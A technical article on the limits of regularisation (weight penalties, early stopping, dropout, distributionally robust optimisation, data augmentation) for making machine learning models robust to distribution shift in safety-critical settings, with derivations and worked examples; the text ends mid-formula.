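# Limits of regularisation for model robustness in open, safety-critical environments

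## What regularisation does and what an open environment asks of a model

Regularisation is a family of machine learning techniques that help a model perform well on data outside its training set. A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs match a collection of examples. Regularisation changes the examples, the procedure or the measure of success so that the model learns patterns that carry over to new cases. Definitions of the term vary in scope. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017), a taxonomy of these methods, includes any supplementary technique that aims at better results on test data. It describes an older textbook definition as slightly too narrow, since that definition covers only changes meant to lower the error on test data and not the error on training data. The broad sense suits a discussion of robustness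 because it includes changes to data and procedures as well as penalties.

A model is robust to a change if its performance stays acceptable when that change happens. This matters for safety because models used in cars, aircraft and diagnostic tools encounter conditions that were not in their training data. Each form of regularisation improves robustness to only some of those conditions.

### Training, overfitting and the penalty

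Suppose a developer has $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ (say, a camera image) and a correct label $y_i$ (say, "pedestrian"). A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong the model $f_w$ with weights $w$ is on one example. Training in its plainest form looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the sample:

$$\hat R(f_w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This average is a stand-in. The developer really wants a low expected loss over the whole distribution $P$ that produced the examples:

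$$R_P(f_w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big].$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so developers estimate $R_P$ on a test set, a random portion of the data that they hold back from training. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines overfitting as fitting closer to the training data than to the underlying distribution. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can exactly fit measurements of a car's stopping distance at ten different speeds, including the measurement errors. Its training loss is then zero, but it may swing so wildly between the measured points that its prediction at an eleventh speed is worthless.

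The standard remedy adds a term to the objective:

$$\min_w \; \hat R(f_w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

The penalty $\Omega(w)$ is larger for some solutions than for others, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets its strength. A common choice for $\Omega$ is the sum of the squared weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain training. A very large $\lambda$ constrains the model too much to fit even the real pattern, which is called underfitting. Developers usually try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set, another held-back portion of the same data.

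In *Deep Learning*, Bishop and Bishop (2024) explain the gain from regularisation as a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance measures how much the trained model would differ if the developer trained it again on a fresh sample. Bias is the error that remains after averaging across all such samples. For squared loss, the expected error is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model can remove.

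A penalty lowers variance but adds bias, so a strength that reduces error in one situation can increase it in another. Suppose a quantity has the true value 1 and the only evidence is one measurement, whose noise has variance 1. Using the measurement as the estimate gives no bias, a variance of 1 and so an expected squared error of 1. A squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$ halves the estimate, which gives a squared bias of 0.25, a variance of 0.25 and an error of 0.5. If the true value is 3, the same penalty gives a squared bias of 2.25 and an error of 2.5, while the unpenalised estimate still has an error of 1. A validation set can only show which strength suits the situation its data came from.

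This account is incomplete for large neural networks. As a network grows, its error on new data can fall, then rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, and then fall again. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) review this pattern, known as double descent, in *Regularisation in neural networks*. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* similarly notes that a more expressive network can generalise better even when a smaller one already fits every training example.

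Regularisation's ordinary benefit is also less dependable than its routine use suggests. Opperman and colleagues compared a range of techniques on ten numeric and image datasets, using two types of network. Penalty terms improved performance only on the numeric datasets, while batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, helped only on the image datasets. In many cases regularisation made results worse.

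### The assumption of a single distribution

Everything above supposes that training data and operating data come from one distribution. Dive into Deep Learning is blunt about this: without that assumption, or some other in its place, nothing follows about performance on new data. Write $Q$ for the distribution met in operation. The gap between the loss in the field and the loss in training then splits into two parts:

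$$R_Q(f) - \hat R(f) = \big[R_P(f) - \hat R(f)\big] + \big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big].$$

*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that takes its examples from wireless systems, makes the same distinction between generalisation within a distribution and robustness beyond it. The left bracket comes from having a finite sample, and more data from $P$ tends to shrink it. The right bracket comes from the difference between laboratory and field, which more data from $P$ does not reduce and a test set drawn from $P$ cannot reveal.

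The setting determines how large the right bracket can become. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) says that most research assumes a closed environment, in which the list of labels, the available measurements, the data distribution and the goal all stay fixed. In an open environment any of them may change, and nobody can list the possible inputs beforehand. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds that conventional studies also treat the model as fixed once it is in use. According to Zhou, simulating the changes in advance and training on the simulations works only when the developer knows, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and in most practical tasks the developer does not.

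### Kinds of distribution shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as a case where the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training, $P(x,y)$, differs from the one in operation, $Q(x,y)$. Kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes, so $P(x) \neq Q(x)$, but the relation $P(y \mid x)$ between input and label stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on footage from dry summer days might be used in November fog. The images look different, but a person in the road should still be labelled as a person. If both input distributions are known, the developer can correct for the change by giving each training example the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, so that any foggy scenes in the training data count for more. If there are no such scenes,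 there is nothing to reweight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the resulting estimates have very large or even infinite variance unless the two distributions are close. They also call the assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same very strong and untestable. Being untestable is worse for safety, because a model can then fail without anyone noticing.

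Class frequencies can also change, so that $P(y) \neq Q(y)$, while each class looks the same as before. For example, suppose a diagnostic model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. In the specialist clinic that supplied the training data, 20% of patients are ill, and about 69% of flagged patients have the disease. If the model is then used for general screening, where 1% of patients are ill, that figure drops to about 8%, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

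In other cases the relation between input and label changes, $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$, which is often called concept drift. A road sign with a red ring around the number 50 means a limit of 50 miles per hour in Britain and 50 kilometres per hour in France. A car that recognised the sign correctly but applied the British meaning in a French town would drive at about 80 kilometres per hour.

Shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, cause a related failure. Liu and colleagues discuss them as spurious correlations. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable scanner, a model trained there may learn to treat the look of that scanner's images as a sign of illness. It will then make mistakes in a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone.

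Finally, a model in operation may encounter objects from classes it has no label for. In the notation of *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which tests a model for tabular data, some label belongs to $L^{\text{test}}$ but not to $L^{\text{train}}$. A classifier that can only choose between car, bike and bus cannot label a horse correctly. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. Made-up training examples help little because, as Zhou notes, a developer can hardly imagine which unknown class will appear. Anomaly detection does not always work either, because an object from a new class may be indistinguishable from unusual members of the known classes.

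In practice these changes often occur together. A car that crosses a border in winter encounters new weather, a different mix of vehicles and signs with different meanings. Such changes can reduce a model's accuracy without reducing its stated confidence. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis made with such high confidence that nobody flags the data for human inspection.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

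The quantity $R_P$ is an average risk: it weighs each situation by how often it occurs under one distribution. A developer who expects the distribution to change can instead name a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, and ask how badly the model could do on any of them:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value over the set, or the limit that the values approach. Training for the worst case means choosing the model that makes $R_{\mathcal{U}}$ as small as possible. The model's average loss on the operating distribution cannot exceed $R_{\mathcal{U}}$ if that distribution lies inside $\mathcal{U}$, but the formula gives no bound if it lies outside. Under certain technical conditions, adding a penalty to the training objective is equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss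 over a set of this type.

The choice of set therefore matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues write that it depends on the problem and follows no universal principles. Even a set containing every distribution "close" to the training data depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose a loose cable turns one camera frame in a thousand into garbage. The total variation distance, which counts how much probability has moved but ignores how far, is at most 0.001. The Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far each frame has moved, can be very large. Now suppose a film of dirt dims every frame slightly. The Wasserstein distance is small, but the total variation distance can reach its maximum of 1. A model protected against shifts that are small by one measure may have no protection against shifts that are small by the other.

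Wider protection is also wasteful when conditions are easy. Wang and colleagues compare it to a driver who copes with fog by always going slowly, which is safe over a wide range of conditions but wastes time on a clear day. Their alternative is to sense the fog and adjust to it, but this requires up-to-date information about the conditions, which a fixed model does not have.

### Rare failures in stated conditions

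In consumer products, low average risk is often good enough. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, observe that the owner of a smart camera can delete an out-of-focus photograph, whereas errors in a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis can cause irreversible harm. Safety requirements for such systems therefore concern rare, severe failures.

The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. For an automated shuttle, it might specify urban roads, speeds below 40 kilometres per hour, daylight and no snow. The requirements on the model follow from these conditions. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a classifier of British road signs, whose requirements come from those of a self-driving car intended for use in the UK. A developer with a narrow ODD has fewer distributions to consider.

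High average accuracy within an ODD can still hide failures in rare, dangerous situations. For example, 500 of a million camera frames might show a child stepping out between parked cars. A detector that misses all 500 and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99.95%. A detector that catches every child but raises false alarms on 2,000 frames of empty road has an accuracy of 99.8%. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose the first detector, even though it never detects the child.

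A penalty can push in the same direction. If each miss adds a loss of 1, learning to recognise the child lowers the average loss by only 0.0005. If the weights needed for that skill raise $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ by more than 0.0005, the regularised optimum leaves the skill out. Zhou warns more generally that oversimplified smoothing may suppress rare but important events along with the noise. A developer can give the 500 frames more weight, but only if somebody has thought of the situation and collected examples of it.

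Zhou proposes that, with high probability, a model's error should stay below a small $\epsilon_1$ in the common region of the data and below a looser $\epsilon_2$ in the rare region, where $\epsilon_2$ may not exceed a fixed limit that the user can tolerate. Amodei and colleagues list related criteria for systems that learn by trial and error, such as optimising the worst case or keeping the probability of very bad performance small. All of these criteria explicitly include rare cases in the objective, whereas rare cases can have little effect on an average.

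An ODD does not supply the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ that such criteria need. It describes roads, speeds and weather, whereas $\mathcal{U}$ consists of probability distributions over pixels or sensor readings, and there is no ready way to translate "light rain" into a distance between distributions. An ODD also leaves the environment open, because an unexpected object, such as a mattress, can still be lying across a dry motorway in daylight.

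### Four forms of regularisation

Opperman and colleagues sort the many existing techniques by whether they act on the data, the architecture, the training process or the loss function. Four forms bear most directly on robustness:

- penalties on the size of the weights, which limit how sharply the output can respond to the input;
- data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples;
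- adversarial training, which uses the most damaging alteration within a stated limit;
- penalties for differing behaviour across training environments, meaning separate sources of data such as hospitals, cities or cameras.

For each regularisation method, a developer needs to know which changes it protects against and whether operating conditions will stay within those changes. Mathematics or a controlled experiment can often answer the first question. The second depends on the operating environment, such as roads, hospitals and weather, and the training data are the only information about that environment available during training. The limit is most explicit in adversarial training, which assumes that operating conditions will be no worse than the alterations used in development. Wang and colleagues report satisfactory robustness across a wide range of applications, but concede that this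 assumption does not necessarily hold in practice.

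## Penalties on the size of the weights

The most widely used penalties grow with the size of a model's weights and so limit how sharply its output changes with its input. For linear models, adding such a penalty gives exactly the same result as training for the worst case over a particular set of distributions. The drawback is that when this set includes large enough shifts, a linear classifier's output no longer depends on its input.

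### L1, L2 and weight decay

The L2 penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, $\Omega(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, $\Omega(w) = \sum_j |w_j|$. Ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation, is linear regression with an L2 penalty, and the lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

The two penalties shrink weights differently. Suppose a weight's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, so it would settle at $a$ without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L2 penalty multiplies every weight by two thirds, so 3 becomes 2 and 0.4 becomes about 0.27. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from the size of every weight and stops at zero, so 3 becomes 2.5 and 0.4 becomes 0. An L1 penalty therefore removes weak features. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, explain why this is useful in medicine, where genetic data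 can give a model more features than there are patients.

Removing features can also make a model fragile. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading in training. The L1 penalty is the same whether the model gives one sensor a weight of 1 or gives both sensors weights of 0.5. The L2 penalty is half as large when the model splits the weight. If one sensor later fails and reads zero, the model that splits the weight still has half of its signal.

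Developers often apply the L2 penalty through the training procedure. Gradient descent improves the weights in many small steps of size $\eta$, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With an L2 penalty, each step becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla \hat R(f_w).$$

Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a fixed proportion at each training step, in addition to adjusting them to fit the data. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. The two differ under optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight. With an L2 penalty, this scaling also applies to the penalty's part of the step, so the weights no longer all shrink by the same proportion.

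### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping limits the weights without any penalty term. The developer starts with weights near zero, tracks the error on the validation set and stops training when that error no longer falls. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with its minimum at $w_j^*$ and curvature $h_j$ in the direction of weight $j$. The values after $t$ steps from zero, and at the optimum with an L2 penalty, are

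$$w_j^{\text{stop}} = \big[1 - (1-\eta h_j)^t\big]\,w_j^*, \qquad w_j^{\text{L2}} = \frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda}\,w_j^*.$$

Early stopping and an L2 penalty both mainly hold back the weights with low curvature, which the training data determine poorly. After 100 steps of size 0.1, a weight with curvature 0.01 has covered 9.5% of the distance to its minimum. An L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ limits it to 9.1% of that distance. A weight with curvature 1 covers almost the whole distance under early stopping and 91% of it under the penalty.

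Dropout sets a random selection of a network's inputs or internal signals to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. For linear regression the average effect is again a penalty. If each input is dropped with probability $p$ and the surviving inputs are divided by $1-p$ to keep the average score unchanged, the expected squared loss on an example is

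$$\big(y - w^\top x\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

Dropout acts approximately as an L2 penalty that penalises weights more heavily on inputs with large values. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, count both dropout and added noise among the methods that are approximately equivalent to a penalty. Dropout removes signals independently of each other, so it resembles the random loss of a sensor more than it resembles fog, which degrades a whole image at once.

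### From a penalty to a set of distributions

The link between penalties and worst cases comes from regression. In 1997 El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that, when the data contain errors of limited total size, minimising the worst-case error in least-squares regression amounts to Tikhonov regularisation. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, believe that El Ghaoui and Lebret were the first to find such a connection.

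In 2009 Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found the counterpart for the L1 penalty. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with one column per feature, and let an error $\Delta$ change column $j$ by a vector of length at most $c_j$. As Chen and Paschalidis recount, minimising the worst-case error is then the same as minimising an error with an L1 penalty, because

$$\max_{\Delta}\,\big\|y - (X+\Delta)w\big\|_2 = \big\|y - Xw\big\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j|.$$

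Later work considered changes to a probability distribution instead of errors in a data table. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys this field and traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

The distributional version needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another, where work is the amount of dirt moved times the distance it travels. If the total amount is 1, moving every example by 1 takes 1 unit of work, as does moving half of the examples by 2 or one example in a thousand by 1,000. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the training data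 contains every distribution that can be reached with at most $r$ units of work.

### The derivation for a linear classifier

Let each label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x$. The margin $m = y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows almost in proportion to $|m|$ for a large negative one. Changing a label has infinite cost, so only inputs may move.

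Consider first what happens when one input moves from $x$ to $x'$. The slope of the logistic loss always lies between $-1$ and 0, so the loss cannot rise by more than the margin changes:

$$\ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y) \;\le\; \big|w^\top(x'-x)\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_*\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change in the score that moving the input a distance of 1 can cause. If distance between inputs is straight-line distance, the dual norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, which is the L1 penalty.

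Now let the whole distribution change. Any distribution $Q$ in the ball comes from moving the training examples by an average distance of at most $r$. Averaging the inequality over all these moves gives an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \hat R(f_w) + r\,\|w\|_*.$$

To show that the bound is tight, take a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from one training example with margin $m$. Move it a distance $r/\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The cost is $\varepsilon \cdot r/\varepsilon = r$, so the new distribution is still inside the ball. The margin of the moved share is now $m - (r/\varepsilon)\|w\|_*$. Since the logistic loss is never less than minus the margin, the average loss rises by at least

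$$\varepsilon\Big[\tfrac{r}{\varepsilon}\|w\|_* - m - \log(1+e^{-m})\Big] = r\,\|w\|_* - \varepsilon\big[m + \log(1+e^{-m})\big].$$

The last term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $\hat P$ for the distribution of the training examples and $W$ for the Wasserstein distance, the result is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \hat R(f_w) + r\,\|w\|_*.$$

Gao and colleagues prove this equality with a different method for a wider class of losses. The strength of the penalty equals the radius of the ball, and the choice of norm determines which changes to the input count as small.

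Developers usually penalise the squared norm, whereas the equality contains the norm itself. For a linear classifier, the two penalties give the same solutions at different strengths. If training with $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ produces weights $\hat w$, the equivalent radius is $r = \lambda\|\hat w\|_2$. For example, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a weight vector of length 5 give a radius of 0.05. The same $\lambda$ gives a different radius on another dataset, so a developer who sets $\lambda$ learns the size of the protected set only after training.

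The proof also shows that, in the worst case, a vanishing share of the data moves infinitely far, which is physically strange. A 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues finds the same pattern more generally and shows that it disappears if the possible inputs are bounded, as camera pixels are by a maximum brightness. For such inputs, the formula still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss but may overstate it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that the exact problem with bounded inputs is much harder to solve, although a specialised algorithm exists for logistic regression.

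### The cost of a large radius

A small example shows how quickly this kind of protection becomes expensive. Suppose a classifier has one feature and no intercept, so its score is $wx$. Half of the examples belong to each class, and the feature has a mean of $+1$ in the positive class and $-1$ in the negative class. The average of $yx$ is therefore 1, and the slope of the logistic loss at a margin of zero is $-\frac{1}{2}$. This gives

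$$\frac{d\hat R}{dw}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[yx] = -0.5.$$

Raising $w$ from zero lowers the average loss at a rate of at most 0.5, while the penalty $r|w|$ rises at a rate of $r$. Negative weights raise both terms. When the radius $r$ is 0.5 or more, the best weight is therefore zero, and the classifier gives both classes a probability of 50% for every input.

If the feature is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the best weight at smaller radii is $w = \ln\frac{1-r}{r}$. The classifier then gives the correct class a probability of $1-r$.

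| Radius | Best weight | Probability of the correct class | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance that examples move. When the classes are 2 apart, a ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains a distribution in which half of the examples have moved by 1, onto the boundary between the classes. It also contains the distribution that a badly calibrated sensor would produce by adding 0.5 to every reading, but any positive weight would still classify all of those examples correctly. The same would be true if each example could move by at most 0.5 in the most harmful direction, which is the kind of limit that adversarial training uses. A developer who worries only about the sensor must still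 accept a penalty that protects against every distribution in the ball.

The same thing happens with real data. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) describes a logistic regression trained for the worst case on 20 labelled samples from a breast cancer dataset. Its confidence fell to nothing at a radius much smaller than the distance between those samples and the true distribution. The paper explains that the ball's volume grows rapidly with its radius, so the model has to handle an enormous variety of distributions. A developer who made the radius large enough to be sure of covering the true distribution would therefore get a useless classifier.

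### Shifts that small weights do not cover

Some shifts lie outside the ball at every radius. Labels are fixed, so moving the inputs cannot change how common each class is. The equality therefore gives no guarantee for a diagnostic model that moves from a specialist clinic to general screening. Gao and colleagues point out that the equality fails if labels are allowed to change, although the worst case can still be computed for some models.

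A weight penalty can also favour shortcut features, because its effect depends on the scale of each feature and not on its reliability. Suppose a reliable feature takes the values $\pm 1$ and a shortcut takes the values $\pm 3$, and both always agree with the label in training. An L2 penalty leads to weights in the ratio 1 to 3, since the shortcut achieves the same score with a smaller weight. The shortcut then supplies 90% of the score. If its relation to the label reverses in operation, the classifier gets every example wrong.

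Rescaling both features to the same range gives them equal weights, but a reversal then brings the score to zero, which is no better than a guess. An L1 penalty on the original features would put all the weight on the shortcut. Strong L2 penalties can still help against shortcuts when combined with training that targets the worst-performing group.

### Why the training data cannot supply the radius

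The rules that statistical theory offers for choosing the radius $r$ address a different problem. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues interpret $r$ as the largest estimation error against which the developer wants protection. This error is the distance between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it. For $m$-dimensional data, it can shrink no faster than $N^{-1/m}$ as the number of examples $N$ grows. With ten dimensions, halving the error at that rate takes about 1,000 times as much data.

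A ball that is sure to contain the true distribution is therefore often too large to be useful. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues report that a radius proportional to $N^{-1/2}$ is asymptotically optimal, even though the resulting ball is too small to contain the true distribution reliably. Under this rule, the radius should be ten times smaller when there is 100 times as much data.

That advice suits sampling error but not distribution shift. If the operating distribution $Q$ lies at distance $d$ from the training distribution $P$, a radius that shrinks as data accumulate eventually becomes too small to include $Q$. A validation set drawn from $P$ provides no information about $d$, so setting the radius for a future shift requires evidence from outside the training data, such as measurements from the places where the system will operate.

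An estimate of $d$ would be valuable because, if labels are fixed, the average logistic loss of a fixed linear classifier can rise by at most $\|w\|_* d$. But the bound covers only the average loss, which can hide rare failures.

### What carries over to deep networks

In a linear classifier, the weights alone determine how sharply the score responds to the input. In a deep network the response also depends on how the layers combine and on which input the network receives. For a network with layer matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative signals with zero, the equality becomes an upper bound:

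$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \hat R(f) + r\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|.$$

Here $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can stretch a signal. The bound can be very loose because it assumes that the signal one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two signals by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. The product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together multiply each signal by only 0.2, so the bound overstates the network's sensitivity by a factor of 20.

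Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights rather than this product, and that sum can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the penalty but leaves every output the same. Batch normalisation further weakens the link between the penalty and the network's behaviour, because it rescales signals, which cancels the effect of larger weights in the layer before it.

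Gao and colleagues offer a closer approximation. For many smooth losses and a small radius $r$, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus $r$ times a norm of the loss gradient with respect to the data. The gradient term penalises sensitivity directly instead of using the weights as a proxy, but only around the training examples, so it gives no guarantee about an input far from all of them, such as an object the network has never encountered. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain exact results for linear models, but also only an approximation for neural networks.

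### Experiments with stronger weight penalties

For deep networks, then, the effect of a weight penalty under distribution shift is largely an empirical question. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested such a penalty on an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, collects items that appear at random and delivers them to a fixed cell. It earns 15 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each move. The training method, soft actor-critic, trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate how much reward will follow.

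The researchers trained the agent on one pattern of demand, in which items were more likely to appear in some cells than others, and tested it on twelve patterns, including the original. They measured how much it improved on a simple greedy rule. Under the shifted patterns, the standard agent achieved only 20% of the improvement achieved by agents trained on those patterns. It already used an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, which gave the best validation results on the original pattern.

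Enders and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not improve robustness, although they had expected it to help because it might produce a strategy less closely tailored to the training data. At still higher strengths, the agent learned never to move and earned nothing, like the classifier that ignores its input. Other changes to training did help. Replacing at least 40% of the item locations with uniformly random ones raised the figure to about 60–80%, while an objective that penalised variable rewards raised it to as much as 53%.

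These results come from one small simulated task, and the researchers kept the best of three training runs for each setting. The baseline agent already had some L2 penalty, so the comparison leaves open how an agent without one would have performed. Even so, the results show that a penalty tuned on the training distribution can leave a large gap under shift that a stronger penalty does not close.

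Weight decay had a more complicated effect in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025). They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The test strings had equal numbers in the wrong order, such as "))((", so only a model that checked the nesting would reject them.

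Li and colleagues compared models with one, two and three layers, and with weight decay of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on validation strings of the kind used in training. On the test strings they behaved very differently:

- Of the 30 one-layer models without weight decay, 18 judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. With weight decay, every one-layer model counted.
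- Two-layer models already leaned towards checking the nesting, and weight decay made them do so more reliably.
- In three-layer models, weight decay increased the preference for counting.

Whether weight decay helped thus depended on the intended rule and the depth of the network. If the developer wanted a model that checks nesting, weight decay improved the two-layer models and made the three-layer models worse. The one-layer models never learned to check nesting with or without weight decay, but they did become more consistent with it. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the removal of mechanisms left over from early in training, which had no visible effect on familiar strings but still influenced the answers on unfamiliar ones.

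The models had at most about 153,000 parameters and were trained on an artificial task, so the direction of the effect at each depth may not carry over to larger networks. Whatever the direction of the effect, a developer could not have used validation accuracy to tell which rule each model had learned, because it was nearly identical across all 270 models.

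## Data augmentation

A weight penalty limits a model's response to all changes in its input, whether or not they are likely in operation. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, lets the developer choose the changes. For example, a developer who expects dim light can darken some of the training images and keep their labels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes augmentation as a dominant approach to coping with degraded images and says that it consistently improves robustness. In other experiments, the gains are often large but less consistent, and they depend on the method, the dataset and how closely the degraded images resemble the altered copies.

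### Training on a neighbourhood

Let $A$ be a distribution of alterations, such as rotations by a random angle. Training with augmentation minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[\ell\big(f_w(a(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\big].$$

The training program draws a new random alteration each time it uses an example. This objective favours the same answer across a neighbourhood of $x_i$, whereas plain training constrains the model's output only at $x_i$. If a model fits a mislabelled image by changing its answer sharply at that point, it now has a high loss on any nearby copies of correctly labelled images.

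The choice of $A$ defines the neighbourhood. Rotating an image by ten degrees can change most of its pixels, so the copy may be far from the original in pixel distance even though a person barely notices the difference.

### Why small noise acts as a penalty on slope

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little random noise to the inputs has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty. Suppose the model has one output, the loss is squared error, and each component of the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise, $f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon^\top\nabla f(x)$. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

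$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(y-f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] \;\approx\; (y-f(x))^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2.$$

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. Another term depends on the curvature of $f$, but it averages to zero once the model's output matches the average label for each input.

For a linear model, $\nabla f(x) = w$, so the result is exact and noise adds an L2 penalty of $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$. For a deep network, noise penalises the slope around each training example. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a slope of 5 adds 0.25 to the loss and a slope of 1 adds 0.01.

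The same calculation shows why other alterations give narrower protection. Suppose an alteration moves $x$ by a small random amount in one direction $t(x)$, such as the pixel changes that a slight rotation causes. If that amount has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty becomes

$$\sigma^2\,\big(t(x)^\top\nabla f(x)\big)^2.$$

This discourages a response to rotation but does not restrict the slope in directions orthogonal to $t(x)$. A model could respond strongly to a change of colour and incur no penalty.

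### Mixup and AugMix

Mixup blends pairs of training examples, including their labels:

$$\tilde x = \mu x_i + (1-\mu)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \mu y_i + (1-\mu)y_j.$$

In mixup, each label is a list of class probabilities. If $\mu = 0.7$, a blend of a car and a bus has the label "70% car, 30% bus". The training program draws $\mu$ from a Beta distribution, usually with both parameters equal to a mixing strength $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\mu$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, most blends stay close to one of the two originals. According to *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), mixup helps because it makes the model's output change smoothly and linearly between examples.

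AugMix alters one image at a time and keeps its label:

1. It copies the image into several chains, usually three, and applies a few random operations to each copy, such as a rotation, a shift or a change of colour.
2. It overlays the results with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this overlay with the original image, again in random proportions.
4. It repeats the process to make a second altered copy, then penalises the model for giving different answers to the original and the two copies.

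If the three sets of class probabilities are $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is their average, the penalty is

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p),$$

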